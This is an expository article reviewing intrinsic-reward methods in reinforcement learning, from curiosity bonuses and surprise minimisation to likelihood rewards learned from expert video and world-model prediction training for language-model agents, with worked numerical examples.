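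Training on stored experience reduces forgetting only while that experience remains in the store. Keller and colleagues used a store of 500,000 steps, while exploration in Craftax lasted 5 million. If the store discarded its oldest steps first, as such stores usually do, then by the end of exploration the world model was training on only the last tenth of what the agent had seen. The study did not measure how much the model forgot. Forgetting may also help, since the bonus would return on old routes and could lead a detached agent back to its frontier.

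### Features that drift or collapse

When the world model predicts learned features, the reward also changes because the features change as the encoder trains. Burda and colleagues note that the model's own learning unavoidably changes the reward, but say designers should keep changes in the features to a minimum.

A fixed random encoder avoids drift, and BYOL-Explore reduces it by using a slowly updated copy of its encoder. Burda and colleagues also considered training the encoder first and then freezing it. But the training data would have to come from something like a random agent, which rarely gets far from the start, so the features might not suit the places that matter later.

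Collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly the same output for every observation, is worse than drift, because the curiosity reward then vanishes everywhere.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) shows that a world model can perform very poorly without a loss that keeps its features informative. It replaces DreamerV3's image reconstruction with prediction of the next observation's features. The agent scored 16.2 per cent on Crafter, compared with 14.5 per cent for DreamerV3, on a scale that gives extra weight to rare achievements. With neither reconstruction nor feature prediction, the score fell to 3.2 per cent.

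An earlier variant that trained its world model partly by predicting actions scored 7.3 per cent. Hauri and Zenke suspect that actions are a weak signal in Crafter, which would also be a concern for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). Their own agent's score fell to 12.7 per cent when they stopped the reward predictor from shaping its features, so part of its success depended on the task reward, which a reward-free agent would not have. All these agents trained their policies on the task reward, so the results show damage to the world model and not to a curiosity reward computed from it.

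To prevent collapse, Hauri and Zenke treat the actual next features as a fixed target and train the predictor faster than the encoder. Keller and colleagues' two models without reconstruction use a loss on correlations:

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + 0.0005 \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between predicted feature $i$ and target feature $j$. A feature that never varies can't correlate with anything, so it incurs the full penalty of 1 in the first sum. The second sum discourages different features from carrying the same information.

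### Keeping rewards and observations on a steady scale

The most common stabiliser divides each curiosity reward by a running estimate of a standard deviation $\sigma_t$:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \frac{r_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Burda and colleagues did this in their study of curiosity without task rewards. Doing so corrects the overall scale, but not the change in one place relative to another, so the critic in the door example would still lag.

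A fixed multiplier is a poor substitute for normalising the bonus. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) reports that multipliers from 0.001 to 1 worked badly because the size of the bonus changed during training. Yuan and colleagues tested eight intrinsic rewards and found that, with almost all of them, agents failed to explore unless the rewards were normalised. In Mario, rescaling rewards to a set range was more reliable than dividing them by a standard deviation.

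Normalisation also magnifies whatever error remains once the model has learned most of the environment, so the bonus may never shrink enough for the task reward to dominate. Yuan and colleagues' framework therefore allows the curiosity weight to decay on a schedule, $\beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\kappa)^t$, where $\kappa$ sets the rate. The designer then has to choose this rate, which Schäfer and colleagues found difficult.

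Observations also need a steady scale, especially if the encoder or target network is random and frozen. Suppose all the pixels in a game lie between 0.50 and 0.52. A frozen network may give almost the same output for every screen, and the predictor will quickly match it even for screens the agent has never seen. The usual fix is to subtract each pixel's running mean and divide by its running standard deviation. In Yuan and colleagues' Mario test, RND scored zero without this step.

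Small choices like these can determine whether a method seems to work. Yuan and colleagues compared their own implementations with earlier results. One of the bonuses, RIDE, rewards the agent when its features change from one state to the next.

| Task | Bonus | Earlier success (%) | *RLeXplore* success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, 8 × 8 grid | RND | 0 | 82 |
| Locked door, 8 × 8 grid | ICM | 20 | 83 |
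| Locked door, 16 × 16 grid | RND | 0 | 60 |
| Locked door, 16 × 16 grid | ICM | 0 | 60 |
| Locked door, 16 × 16 grid | RIDE | 25 | 12 |
| Super Mario Bros. | ICM | 30 | 30 |

The implementations differ in more than normalisation, so the table doesn't measure the effect of any single choice. Tuning is still necessary with good defaults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) uses the settings Yuan and colleagues recommend, but still searches over the initial curiosity weight. The best value was 0.25 for grid worlds and 0.1 for two sets of video games.

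### Keeping the task separate from the bonus

When an agent also has a task reward, a single critic must estimate the sum of that fixed reward and a bonus that changes during training. The RND agent estimates the value of each separately, so that changes in the bonus don't disturb what it has learned about the task.

The evidence for this is mixed. Burda and colleagues expected that using two estimates would help on its own, but in Montezuma's Revenge a single estimate did slightly better when both returns stopped at the end of the episode. Yuan and colleagues found that two estimates did clearly better in a maze with a reward only at the goal. Neither study explains the difference.

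Schäfer and colleagues separate the policies as well. An exploration policy trains on both the task reward and the curiosity bonus and collects all the data, while a second policy learns from that data using only the task reward. In some tasks, the second policy reached higher returns than ordinary curious agents with up to about 40 per cent fewer steps, and it was less sensitive to the size of the bonus and how quickly it faded.

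But the second policy has to learn from actions it didn't choose. One version of the method corrects for this by weighting each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. If the exploration policy takes an action with probability 0.01 and the task policy would take it with probability 0.9, that sample gets a weight of 90. Schäfer and colleagues found that training was unstable in several tasks, and they reduced the instability by penalising the two policies for becoming too different. The exploration policy's reward still changes during training.

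### Showing the agent what the bonus depends on

Creus Castanyer and colleagues give the agent the missing information as an extra input. If the bonus depends on visit counts, that input is the table of counts. The reward is then a fixed function of what the agent observes. In the door example, the critic could learn one value for "at A, door visited once" and another for "at A, door visited three times", and neither would go out of date.

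The researchers tested this in a maze where reaching the goal takes 75 coordinated actions. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible result only when the agent received the counts as well as the bonus. In another test, trained agents received a false table of counts that showed every square but one as visited. They headed for the unvisited square, so they were clearly using the counts. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a record of where to go next, not just from a steadier reward.

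In DeepSea, the new method's results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. With DQN, which learns action values from stored experience, the method averaged 0.70, 0.65 and 0.42 on grids of 20, 24 and 30 rows. The best scores from Schäfer and colleagues' separate policies were 0.42, 0.63 and 0.10. With the two other algorithms, the new method never scored above 0.13 on these grids.

The approach is much harder to apply to prediction error, because the agent would need to observe the world model's weights, which often number in the millions and change in complicated ways. Creus Castanyer and colleagues list ICM and RND among the bonuses with a moving reward, but they tested their remedy only on visit counts and two other measures of novelty. The largest input they used was a 512 by 512 table of numbers.

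### More training in imagination can hurt

Freezing the world model keeps the reward from changing, but training a policy for a long time inside a frozen model can cause a different problem. In few-shot tests, Keller and colleagues trained a new policy and critic in imagination for either 5,000 or 50,000 updates before real practice began. A third group kept the task networks trained during exploration, which had received the equivalent of 500,000 updates. The results are averages over seven of the best intrinsic rewards.

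In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the agents' initial performance but made them worse after later real practice. Going to 500,000 updates didn't improve initial performance further and harmed later learning even more. But when the two-legged walker learned from images, more imagined training improved both its initial performance and its later learning.

Keller and colleagues suggest that the Craftax model is accurate in familiar situations but poor at predicting the transitions needed for further progress. More training then makes the policy better at exploiting what the model predicts well, and less likely to try anything else. Suppose an agent has learned to make wooden tools but has never mined iron. Its policy might still try mining about once in 20 opportunities. After longer training in a model that has learned nothing about iron, it might try only once in 1,000.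 The walker's movements have less of this step-by-step structure, so its model probably has fewer important gaps.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The 500,000-update group also differs from the other two in more than the number of updates, because its networks trained while the world model was still changing. The comparison between 5,000 and 50,000 updates is therefore the clearest evidence of a conflict.

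### A fixed reward that may never arrive

Learning from a task reward avoids most of this instability. The critic's target still changes with the policy, but the reward for a given transition stays fixed, so the value estimates can converge. If the agent never finds the reward, though, they converge to zero and the policy gets no meaningful gradient, as happened in Burda and colleagues' nine-room maze when the agent trained without curiosity.

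Yuan and colleagues trained an agent on a single maze where it never found the goal without a curiosity bonus. Adding the bonus helped a great deal, particularly with separate value estimates. They also trained agents on 200 different mazes, some of which probably had the goal near the start. There, the agent reached the goal about half the time with the task reward alone, and adding a bonus brought no significant improvement.

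## Can an agent be rewarded for outcomes its model finds probable?

A curiosity reward fades as the world model learns, which causes much of the instability described in the last section. Surprise minimisation reverses the sign of this reward, so the reward for a familiar situation grows the longer the agent stays in it. In SMiRL (Berseth and colleagues), the reward for each step is $\log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$, where $\theta_t$ summarises the states visited so far in the current episode. After each action, the agent computes the reward for the new state, adds that state to its record and refits the model. It wipes the record when the episode ends. The policy receives $\theta_t$ as an extra input. Creus Castanyer and colleagues later used the same remedy for a changing reward, with visit counts as the input.

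In Tetris, the model can record how often each cell of the board has been full. Suppose a cell has been empty on nine of the ten steps so far. The agent gets a reward of $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$ if the cell is empty on the next step and $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ if it is full. If a pile of blocks fills 20 such cells, the reward for that step is about 44 lower than if they had stayed empty. The agent can avoid this by completing rows, which the game then removes.

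Because the agent maximises the sum of these rewards, it can accept some surprise now to have less later. In one test, enemies chased the agent through a building where the doors to a safe room were in a different place each time. The trained agent searched for the doors, although finding them was more surprising than staying put. But it discovered the safe room only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited states.

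### Worlds that are disruptive by default

After training in Tetris, the SMiRL agent and an agent penalized for losing both played almost perfectly and no longer lost. Agents trained with ICM or RND got worse over time because they earned more reward by making new patterns of blocks than by clearing rows. In two Doom scenarios where enemies throw fireballs, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge. A simulated humanoid trained with SMiRL learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it, whereas the novelty-seeking agents jumped off both.

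All these worlds become disorderly if the agent does nothing useful. Berseth and colleagues measured this by comparing the entropy of the states reached by an agent trained with RND, one trained with SMiRL and one acting at random.

| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, defending a line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
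| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A negative sum means an agent can remove more disorder than it can add. In Tetris, random play already produces nearly as much variety as deliberate novelty-seeking, so an agent can add little more. Most of the Atari games they measured lacked a clearly negative sum, and they expected SMiRL to do poorly on them.

However, a negative sum doesn't guarantee a good score. In a simplified Space Invaders, Hugessen and colleagues found that an agent trained on the game score had about the same entropy as a random agent, so controlling entropy there has little to do with winning. SMiRL works in Tetris because the actions that keep the board orderly also happen to keep the agent alive.

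The designer can influence which outcomes are rewarded by choosing what the agent observes. Berseth and colleagues note that adding or removing a sensor changes what counts as surprising, and suggest that people could specify tasks this way. For example, a robot that can't see the weather gets no reward for building a shelter unless it can sense the cold.

Seeking novelty and avoiding surprise can also work together. SMiRL measures surprise within one episode, whereas a curiosity reward usually measures it against everything the agent has experienced. A humanoid on a treadmill didn't learn to walk well with SMiRL alone, but adding a curiosity reward helped it find a gait that kept it on the treadmill longer. The curiosity reward led it to try new movements, and SMiRL rewarded those that kept the episode predictable.

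### The dark room

An agent rewarded for familiar outcomes can simply find a place where nothing happens and stay there, as Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-minimising agent did in the maze.

Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem. They have debated it mainly as an objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. The principle holds that living things survive by keeping surprise low, through both perception and action. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The philosopher asks why, if organisms minimise surprise, animals don't find a dark corner and stay there.

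Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger is itself easy to predict, so an animal's eventual need to eat doesn't seem to explain why it would leave a dark room. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's forecast for someone lying there: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

Whether this applies to an artificial agent depends on its model. SMiRL's model ignores the order of events, so each new level of hunger would be improbable, and the agent would have some reason to eat. A world model that predicts the next level of hunger from the current one would make almost no error, and an agent rewarded for the model's accuracy could starve while losing little or no reward.

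### Letting the agent choose the sign

One way out is to let the agent switch between avoiding and seeking surprise. Hugessen and colleagues' agent chooses one of the two at the start of each episode, using a bandit algorithm, which tries both options and increasingly picks the one that has done better. The bandit can't use the task reward, so its feedback is the amount by which the agent changed the entropy of its surroundings:

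$$f = \left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|.$$

$H_{\text{agent}}$ is the entropy of the states visited in the episode, and $H_{\text{random}}$ is the same quantity for an agent acting at random. If random play gives an entropy of 100, seeking surprise raises it to 120 and avoiding surprise lowers it to 40, then the feedback is 0.2 for seeking surprise and 0.6 for avoiding it, so the agent learns to avoid surprise.

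The agent settled on seeking surprise in the maze and avoiding it in Tetris, and did well in both. In a large field of butterflies, it learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of them. But in a small field, where even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, it settled on seeking surprise and learned not to catch them. The feedback measures how much the agent can change, but doesn't measure whether the change is useful. On simplified Atari games, the agent matched the task-trained agent in Freeway, but in Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, entropy had little connection with the score.

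*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) uses SMiRL's reward with both signs in each episode. Two policies take turns controlling the same body. The Control policy gets SMiRL's reward, and the Explore policy gets the negative of whatever Control earns on its next turn. Explore is therefore rewarded for leaving the body where Control can't easily return to familiar states. Leaving it in a dark room would earn Explore a low reward, because Control would earn a high one there.

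A noisy television is little use either, provided that Control can walk away from it. An agent that simply maximises the entropy of its observations has no such protection. Fickinger and colleagues show that it would ideally spend a share of its time in state $i$ equal to

$$\mu_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}},$$

where $h_i$ is the randomness of what the agent sees in that state. If 99 rooms are perfectly still and one contains a television with $h = 5$, the agent spends 60 per cent of its time with the television. With two policies, Explore is paid only for the surprise that remains after Control has acted.

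Fickinger and colleagues prove that this leads to full coverage of the environment if, roughly, quiet states are always near enough for Control to reach. They also report better exploration than RND and SMiRL. Hugessen and colleagues object that training two opposed policies can be unstable. This is plausible because each policy's reward changes whenever the other learns.

### Preferred states inside the model

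Friston's reply to the dark-room problem is that surprise depends on the agent's model. A dark room has low entropy, but it surprises an agent whose model predicts being somewhere else. If one agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.99 and another's gives it 0.01, then in the same unchanging room the first agent's surprise is 0.01 nats per step and the second's is 4.6. The second agent can reduce its surprise by leaving.

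Active inference, the account of behaviour based on the free-energy principle, gives the agent prior preferences, which are expectations it acts to make come true. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) describes goals as predictions held with high confidence. Some are innate, such as those about the state of the body, and others come from habit or from parents and peers.

This does get the agent out of the room, but it also seems to bring the goal back in. Suppose a designer has a task reward $R(s)$ and defines the preferred distribution as

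$$\tilde{p}(s) = \frac{e^{R(s)}}{Z}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \log \tilde{p}(s) = R(s) - \log Z.$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In episodes of fixed length, an agent that maximises $\log \tilde{p}$ has the same best policy as one that maximises $R$. For example, a preferred probability of 0.9 for being fed and 0.1 for being hungry is equivalent to a reward of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for being fed and 0 for being hungry. Animals may have got their preferences from evolution, but someone has to write a program's preferences or provide data from which it can learn them.

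Sun and Firestone make a related objection to the theory itself. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, the same kind of explanation would fit any behaviour. Another of their articles, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), adds the case of someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight and asks friends to stop them. If predictions drove action, this one would make them drink. For an artificial agent, the example shows that a forecast of what will happen has to be separate from a description of what should happen. That description then serves as a task reward.

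Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences*, without appealing to preferences, that an agent minimising long-term surprise should leave a dark room because exploring now lets it predict better later. This amounts to rewarding the agent for reducible prediction error. It explains why the agent would explore, but it doesn't explain why the agent would then cook a meal when it can already predict every step.

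### Rewarding what experts would probably do

The preferred distribution can come from examples instead of a formula. Berseth and colleagues filled SMiRL's record with pictures of a Tetris board, including one of a checkerboard pattern, before play began, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble them. When they filled the record with eight recordings of a humanoid walking and added SMiRL's reward to the task reward, the humanoid learned to walk faster and fell less.

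Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a full replacement for the programmed reward. Their method, VIPER, trains a video model on recordings of experts. The model compresses each frame into a grid of codes and learns to predict the next frame's codes from recent frames. Its weights then stay fixed, and a new agent acts in the environment and receives the reward

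$$r_t = \log p_{\text{expert}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k}, \ldots, x_t) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}},$$

where $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$ and $k$ sets how many earlier frames the model sees. The model never sees an action, so ordinary video is enough. The reward is high when the scene unfolds as it does in the expert videos. Unlike a curiosity reward or SMiRL, this term doesn't change as the agent learns.

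The added $r_t^{\text{expl}}$ is a curiosity reward, either ensemble disagreement or RND. Escontrela and colleagues explain why it is necessary using a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, with a log probability of about −511, compared with −673 for a typical sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails. An agent that maximised likelihood alone would therefore always choose heads. Matching the whole distribution requires adding the entropy of the agent's own behaviour, which is 673 for an agent that flips like the coin and zero for one that always chooses heads. The agent that flips like the coin then scores higher, with a total of 0 compared with −511.

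The curiosity reward is a practical substitute for that entropy. When Escontrela and colleagues removed it, the policy's behaviour collapsed. VIPER rewards the agent for frames that are probable under the experts' model and for experience that is still new under the agent's own model.

VIPER's agents trained on 28 tasks without task rewards. On 15 control tasks, they performed almost as well as the experts, which had trained on dense rewards and full information about the state, while VIPER's agents saw only images. They also came close to the experts on seven Atari games. On six robot-arm tasks, they did better than an agent trained on the task reward, because that reward was very sparse and the video model gave useful feedback at every step.

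A video model could also generalise a little. Escontrela and colleagues trained one on videos of two kinds of robot arm, which had 20 tasks in common. The model then provided a useful reward for one arm on a task involving a saucepan, although the training videos showed only the other arm doing that task.

### When the most probable thing is to do nothing

The dark-room problem appeared again in the robot-arm tasks. The expert arms started slowly, so neighbouring frames were almost identical, and the video model gave a high probability to staying still. Policies trained on this reward rarely moved. Using only every fourth frame solved the problem, because a working arm moves noticeably over four frames. Agents also tended to freeze when Escontrela and colleagues replaced the video model with one that predicts a single future instead of a distribution over possible futures.

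In Pong, the opponent never scored in the expert videos. Once the opponent scored against the agent, every frame contained a number that had never appeared there in the training videos, and the agent began to play erratically. Covering the scoreboard in the training videos made play more stable. As with the moving leaves, the reward depended on a detail that didn't matter for the task.

This reward can push an agent away from randomness, whereas a curiosity reward can draw it in. If a scene is unpredictable even when an expert acts, its log probability is low, so the agent gets more reward by avoiding it. Suppose the best route passes a spinning sign that lowers the reward by 3 on each of ten steps, and a detour avoids the sign but adds five quiet steps with a reward of −1 each. The detour's total reward is 25 higher, so the agent would take it even if the task required speed.

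### Rewards for robots from successful behaviour

VIPER needs expert videos that look like the agent's surroundings. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its method, XIPER, translates each of the agent's frames into the style of the expert videos, then computes VIPER's reward. The translator trains on unpaired frames of random behaviour from both settings. In eight tasks the experts were orange and the learner grey, and in three the learner had a thicker body. XIPER beat three alternatives, including VIPER, on most tasks. Yang and colleagues also tested the rewards on a real robot arm, with experts only in simulation. They checked that the rewards were sensible but did not train a policy on them.

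A low likelihood tells the agent that something looks wrong, but not in what way. In *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a model trained only on successful demonstrations predicts how the scene's features should change over the next few frames, and the reward compares that with how they did change. Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. Let $m$ be the smaller change's size divided by the larger's. The reward, before rescaling, is

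$$r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1 - m).$$

The right movement gets a reward of 1. A movement in the right direction but half the expected size gets $0.5 - 0.15 = 0.35$, and the exact opposite movement gets −1. A robot that stalls gets about −0.3, so it no longer benefits from freezing. The method might struggle on tasks that require holding still, because the direction of a tiny change is mostly noise.

The comparison can also reveal errors that a measure of progress misses. If a robot knocks a cup past its target, the task may still look nearly finished even though the last movement was wrong. The paper reports that its reward distinguished success from failure better than progress measures did, and that policies trained on it exploited flaws in the reward less. The tests included four tabletop tasks on a real robot.

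*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that rewards learned from video can respond to visual distractions instead of the task. Its method is meant to isolate the features relevant to the task before modelling how they change, and it improved learning on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks.

### The distal teacher

Training can also use a prediction to determine which way to change the policy's action. Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart worked this out in the early 1990s, and their 1992 paper called it learning with a "distal teacher". The teacher specifies a desired outcome, such as where a ball should land, but not the action that produces it. *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (Jordan and Rumelhart, 1991) describes the problem as having an unknown system between the action and the outcome.

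Training a network to map outcomes directly to actions can fail because several actions may have the same outcome. Without air resistance, a ball thrown at 30 degrees travels as far as one thrown equally hard at 60 degrees. A network trained on both examples may output the average, 45 degrees, which sends the ball 15 per cent too far.

Jordan and Rumelhart instead train a forward model to predict the outcome $\hat{s}$ of an action $a$. The policy acts, and the difference between the desired outcome $s^*$ and the actual outcome $s$ passes back through the forward model to the policy's weights $\theta$:

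$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial \hat{s}}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top} (s^* - s).$$

The middle factor comes from the forward model and describes how the outcome would change if the action changed slightly. Prediction error, the difference between $\hat{s}$ and $s$, trains only the forward model.

Suppose a ball lands 2 metres away for each unit of force, and the target is at 10 metres. The policy uses a force of 3, and the ball lands at 6, which is 4 metres short. If the forward model wrongly estimates 1.5 metres per unit, the signal for the action is $1.5 \times 4 = 6$. With a step size of 0.1, the force rises to 3.6 and the ball lands at 7.2. The corrections continue until the ball reaches the target, at a force of 5. The model's mistake affects only the speed of learning, because the signal uses the gap measured in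 the real world. A reward of −4 would give only the size of the miss, so the policy would have to try other forces to learn whether to throw harder or softer.

Some recent robotics work measures the gap inside the world model instead. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot's policy generates a video of the intended outcome and a sequence of actions. A frozen world model predicts a video of what the actions would lead to, and training reduces the difference between the two videos while bringing the final scene closer to a goal image. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes a simpler reward, the negative squared distance between the features of the imagined scene and those of a goal image.

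This saves time on the real robot, but errors in the model matter much more. In the throwing example, the faulty model predicts that the ball will reach 10 metres at a force of 6.67. Training would stop there, and the real ball would land at 13.3. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that video models often show a task succeeding even when the robot's actions were wrong, and *VLAW* (2026) traces such optimism to training data that consist mostly of successes. Both add failed or nearly successful attempts to the data. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* proposes keeping rollouts short and the policy close to its original behaviour.

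### Where the goal comes from

If VIPER's video model were trained on clumsy players instead of experts, the reward formula would be the same and the predictions might be just as accurate, but the agent would learn to play clumsily. The goal comes from demonstrations in VIPER and *Dream2Reward*, from preferences in active inference, and from a target state in the distal teacher. Prediction measures how far the agent is from that goal or shows which way to move to get closer.

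Likelihood under a model trained on expert videos can replace a programmed reward, and collecting videos may be much easier than writing a formula for folding a shirt. But in VIPER's control and Atari experiments, the experts were themselves agents trained on task rewards, so someone had already designed those rewards. Recordings of people would avoid this for tasks that people can do. The likelihood term would still be highest for behaviour that resembles the recordings, so it would not reward the agent for folding the shirt better than the people recorded.

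## How are language agents trained to predict what their actions do?

A language-model agent's log of one attempt starts with the task, then alternates between what the agent wrote, such as a terminal command, and what came back, such as a list of files or an error message. Unlike VIPER's expert videos, which did not record actions, these logs show every action followed by its result.

Ordinary training uses the results only as something for the agent to read. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one formula covers the usual ways of training on a log:

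$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and the weight $w_t$ sets how strongly training raises that token's probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens an expert wrote have weight 1 and the observations have weight 0.

GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same task, takes the weights from the task reward. Every token the agent wrote in attempt $i$ gets the weight

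$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, each of its tokens gets a weight of 3.87, and each token in the other attempts gets −0.26. GRPO therefore discourages the sensible commands in a failed attempt exactly as much as the one that ruined it. Observations again have a weight of 0. (GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, which the formula leaves out.)

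Wolfe points out in *Agentic World Models* that giving the observations a constant positive weight in the loss is the same as training the network to predict them. This adds little computation, because the network already computes a probability for every token in the log. Several groups have tried it since late 2025, varying what they predict, how they score the prediction and when they train on it.

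### Predict first, then imitate

Early Experience, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, starts from expert demonstrations and works as follows.

1. At each state in the demonstrations, choose several actions that the expert did not take.
2. Carry out each action and record the state it leads to.
3. Train the policy's network to predict these results, along with those of the expert's own actions, using the observation-prediction loss $-\log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.
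4. Train the same network to imitate the expert.

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the expert demonstrations contained 21,031 states. At each state, Zhang and colleagues tried eight alternatives to the expert's action, picked at random from the actions the game allowed. Together with the expert's actions, these gave 189,279 examples. In one example, the task is to put two books on a bed, and the agent is at a desk with three books on it. The expert takes a book. Two of the alternatives are to examine the desk, which has no effect, and to check the agent's inventory, which is empty.

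The method beat imitation alone in all 24 combinations of three models, of 3 to 8 billion weights, and eight benchmarks, with the same number of training updates. The gains ranged from 0.9 points on a question-answering benchmark to 18.4 on WebShop, a simulated online store. On WebShop, the agent predicted a short summary of the next page instead of its full text, so someone had already decided which details to leave out.

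The benefit of prediction training lasted through later training on task rewards with GRPO. On ALFWorld, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 83.6 per cent success with GRPO alone, 93.8 per cent when imitation training came first, and 97.7 per cent when both prediction and imitation training came first.

Demonstrations supply both the actions that the agent learns to copy and the states in which it tries alternatives. The agent depends on them less than it would in plain imitation. On WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation trained on all of them, and on ALFWorld half was enough. Trying nine actions from the same state also requires an environment that can return to that state, which a live booking site, unlike a simulator, usually can't do.

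Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method on ALFWorld in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* and found a much smaller gain. Zhang and colleagues had reported a rise from 78.1 to 82.8 per cent in familiar settings for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the reproduction, imitation alone reached 84.9 per cent, and adding prediction raised this to 85.6. Prediction may help less when the imitation baseline is stronger.

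### Rewarding the prediction

In February 2026, Yu and colleagues published a method designed to work without experts. It collects data by letting an untrained agent attempt the tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent made three attempts at each of 2,048 tasks. For each logged step, the model receives the history and the action taken, reasons in writing about what will happen, and writes a predicted next state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$.

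An embedding model scores the prediction. It turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If $E$ is the embedding model, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}_{t+1}), E(s_{t+1})\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.2 on ALFWorld. GRPO compares eight predictions for the same step and reinforces the reasoning and wording of those that pass.

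The score depends on meaning, so the model doesn't have to guess arbitrary details. In one example, the agent walks to a kitchen countertop, and the trained model predicts a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop has two butter knives, two forks, a spoon, a mug and several other things, each with an identifying number. A loss on exact tokens would penalise the model for every missing number, although nobody could predict them.

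This reward has the opposite sign to curiosity, because the model gets it for predicting correctly. But it doesn't create a dark-room problem, since the actions come from existing logs and the model can't make prediction easier by choosing boring ones. For the same reason, it doesn't encourage exploration. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the logs may contain few examples of actions the untrained agent rarely takes.

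They tested the method on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B and on τ² Bench with Qwen3-8B. In τ² Bench, the agent provides customer service by talking to simulated customers and using software tools to solve their problems.

| Training | ALFWorld success (%) | τ² Bench success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Supervised prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Rewarded prediction | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
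| Supervised prediction, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| Rewarded prediction, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |
| Imitation of experts | 82.5 | 43.7 |

On ALFWorld, rewarding predictions improved the agent without telling it whether it had succeeded, but the gain was only 29 per cent of what the task reward produced. The same training with a reward only for well-formed output reached 15.1 per cent. Rewarding predictions was most useful there as preparation for training with the task reward, since the two together did better than either alone.

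The apparent tie on τ² Bench may mostly reflect the difficulty of training on the task reward there. The benchmark has only 178 training tasks, and task-reward training improved the agent by just 6 points. In the benchmark's official test, which uses GPT-4.1 to play the customers, rewarded prediction scored 45.3 per cent and task-reward training scored 38.0. However, half of the logs used for prediction came from conversations with GPT-4.1, while task-reward training used a different model as the customer, so some of the lead may come from familiarity with GPT-4.1.

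In τ² Bench, tool replies are structured records, and leaving out one field barely changes the embedding. Yu and colleagues therefore used both an embedding model and wording overlap with the real reply to score the agent's predictions. With embeddings alone, the agent reached 34.7 per cent instead of 38.8.

### Why supervised prediction failed on its own

Supervised prediction used the same examples as rewarded prediction but left the agent worse than before any training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its emphasis on exact wording. The model also trained only on writing observations, without any reasoning, which may have weakened its tendency to choose actions. Later training on the task reward brought it back to 80.4 per cent. Early Experience uses much the same prediction loss and avoids this drop, probably because it follows prediction with imitation.

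Supervised prediction also damaged unrelated abilities more than rewarded prediction did. After training on ALFWorld, the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell by 10.1 points with supervised prediction and by 2.4 points with rewarded prediction.

But rewarding agents for prediction could fail just as badly. Before training, Yu and colleagues removed most of the examples that a separately trained predictor found easy. Without this step, success on ALFWorld fell to 2.9 per cent. About 43 per cent of the untrained agent's actions were invalid, and Yu and colleagues report that these actions dominated the reward without the filter. Leaving out the filter did much less harm when they used scripted logs with no invalid actions.

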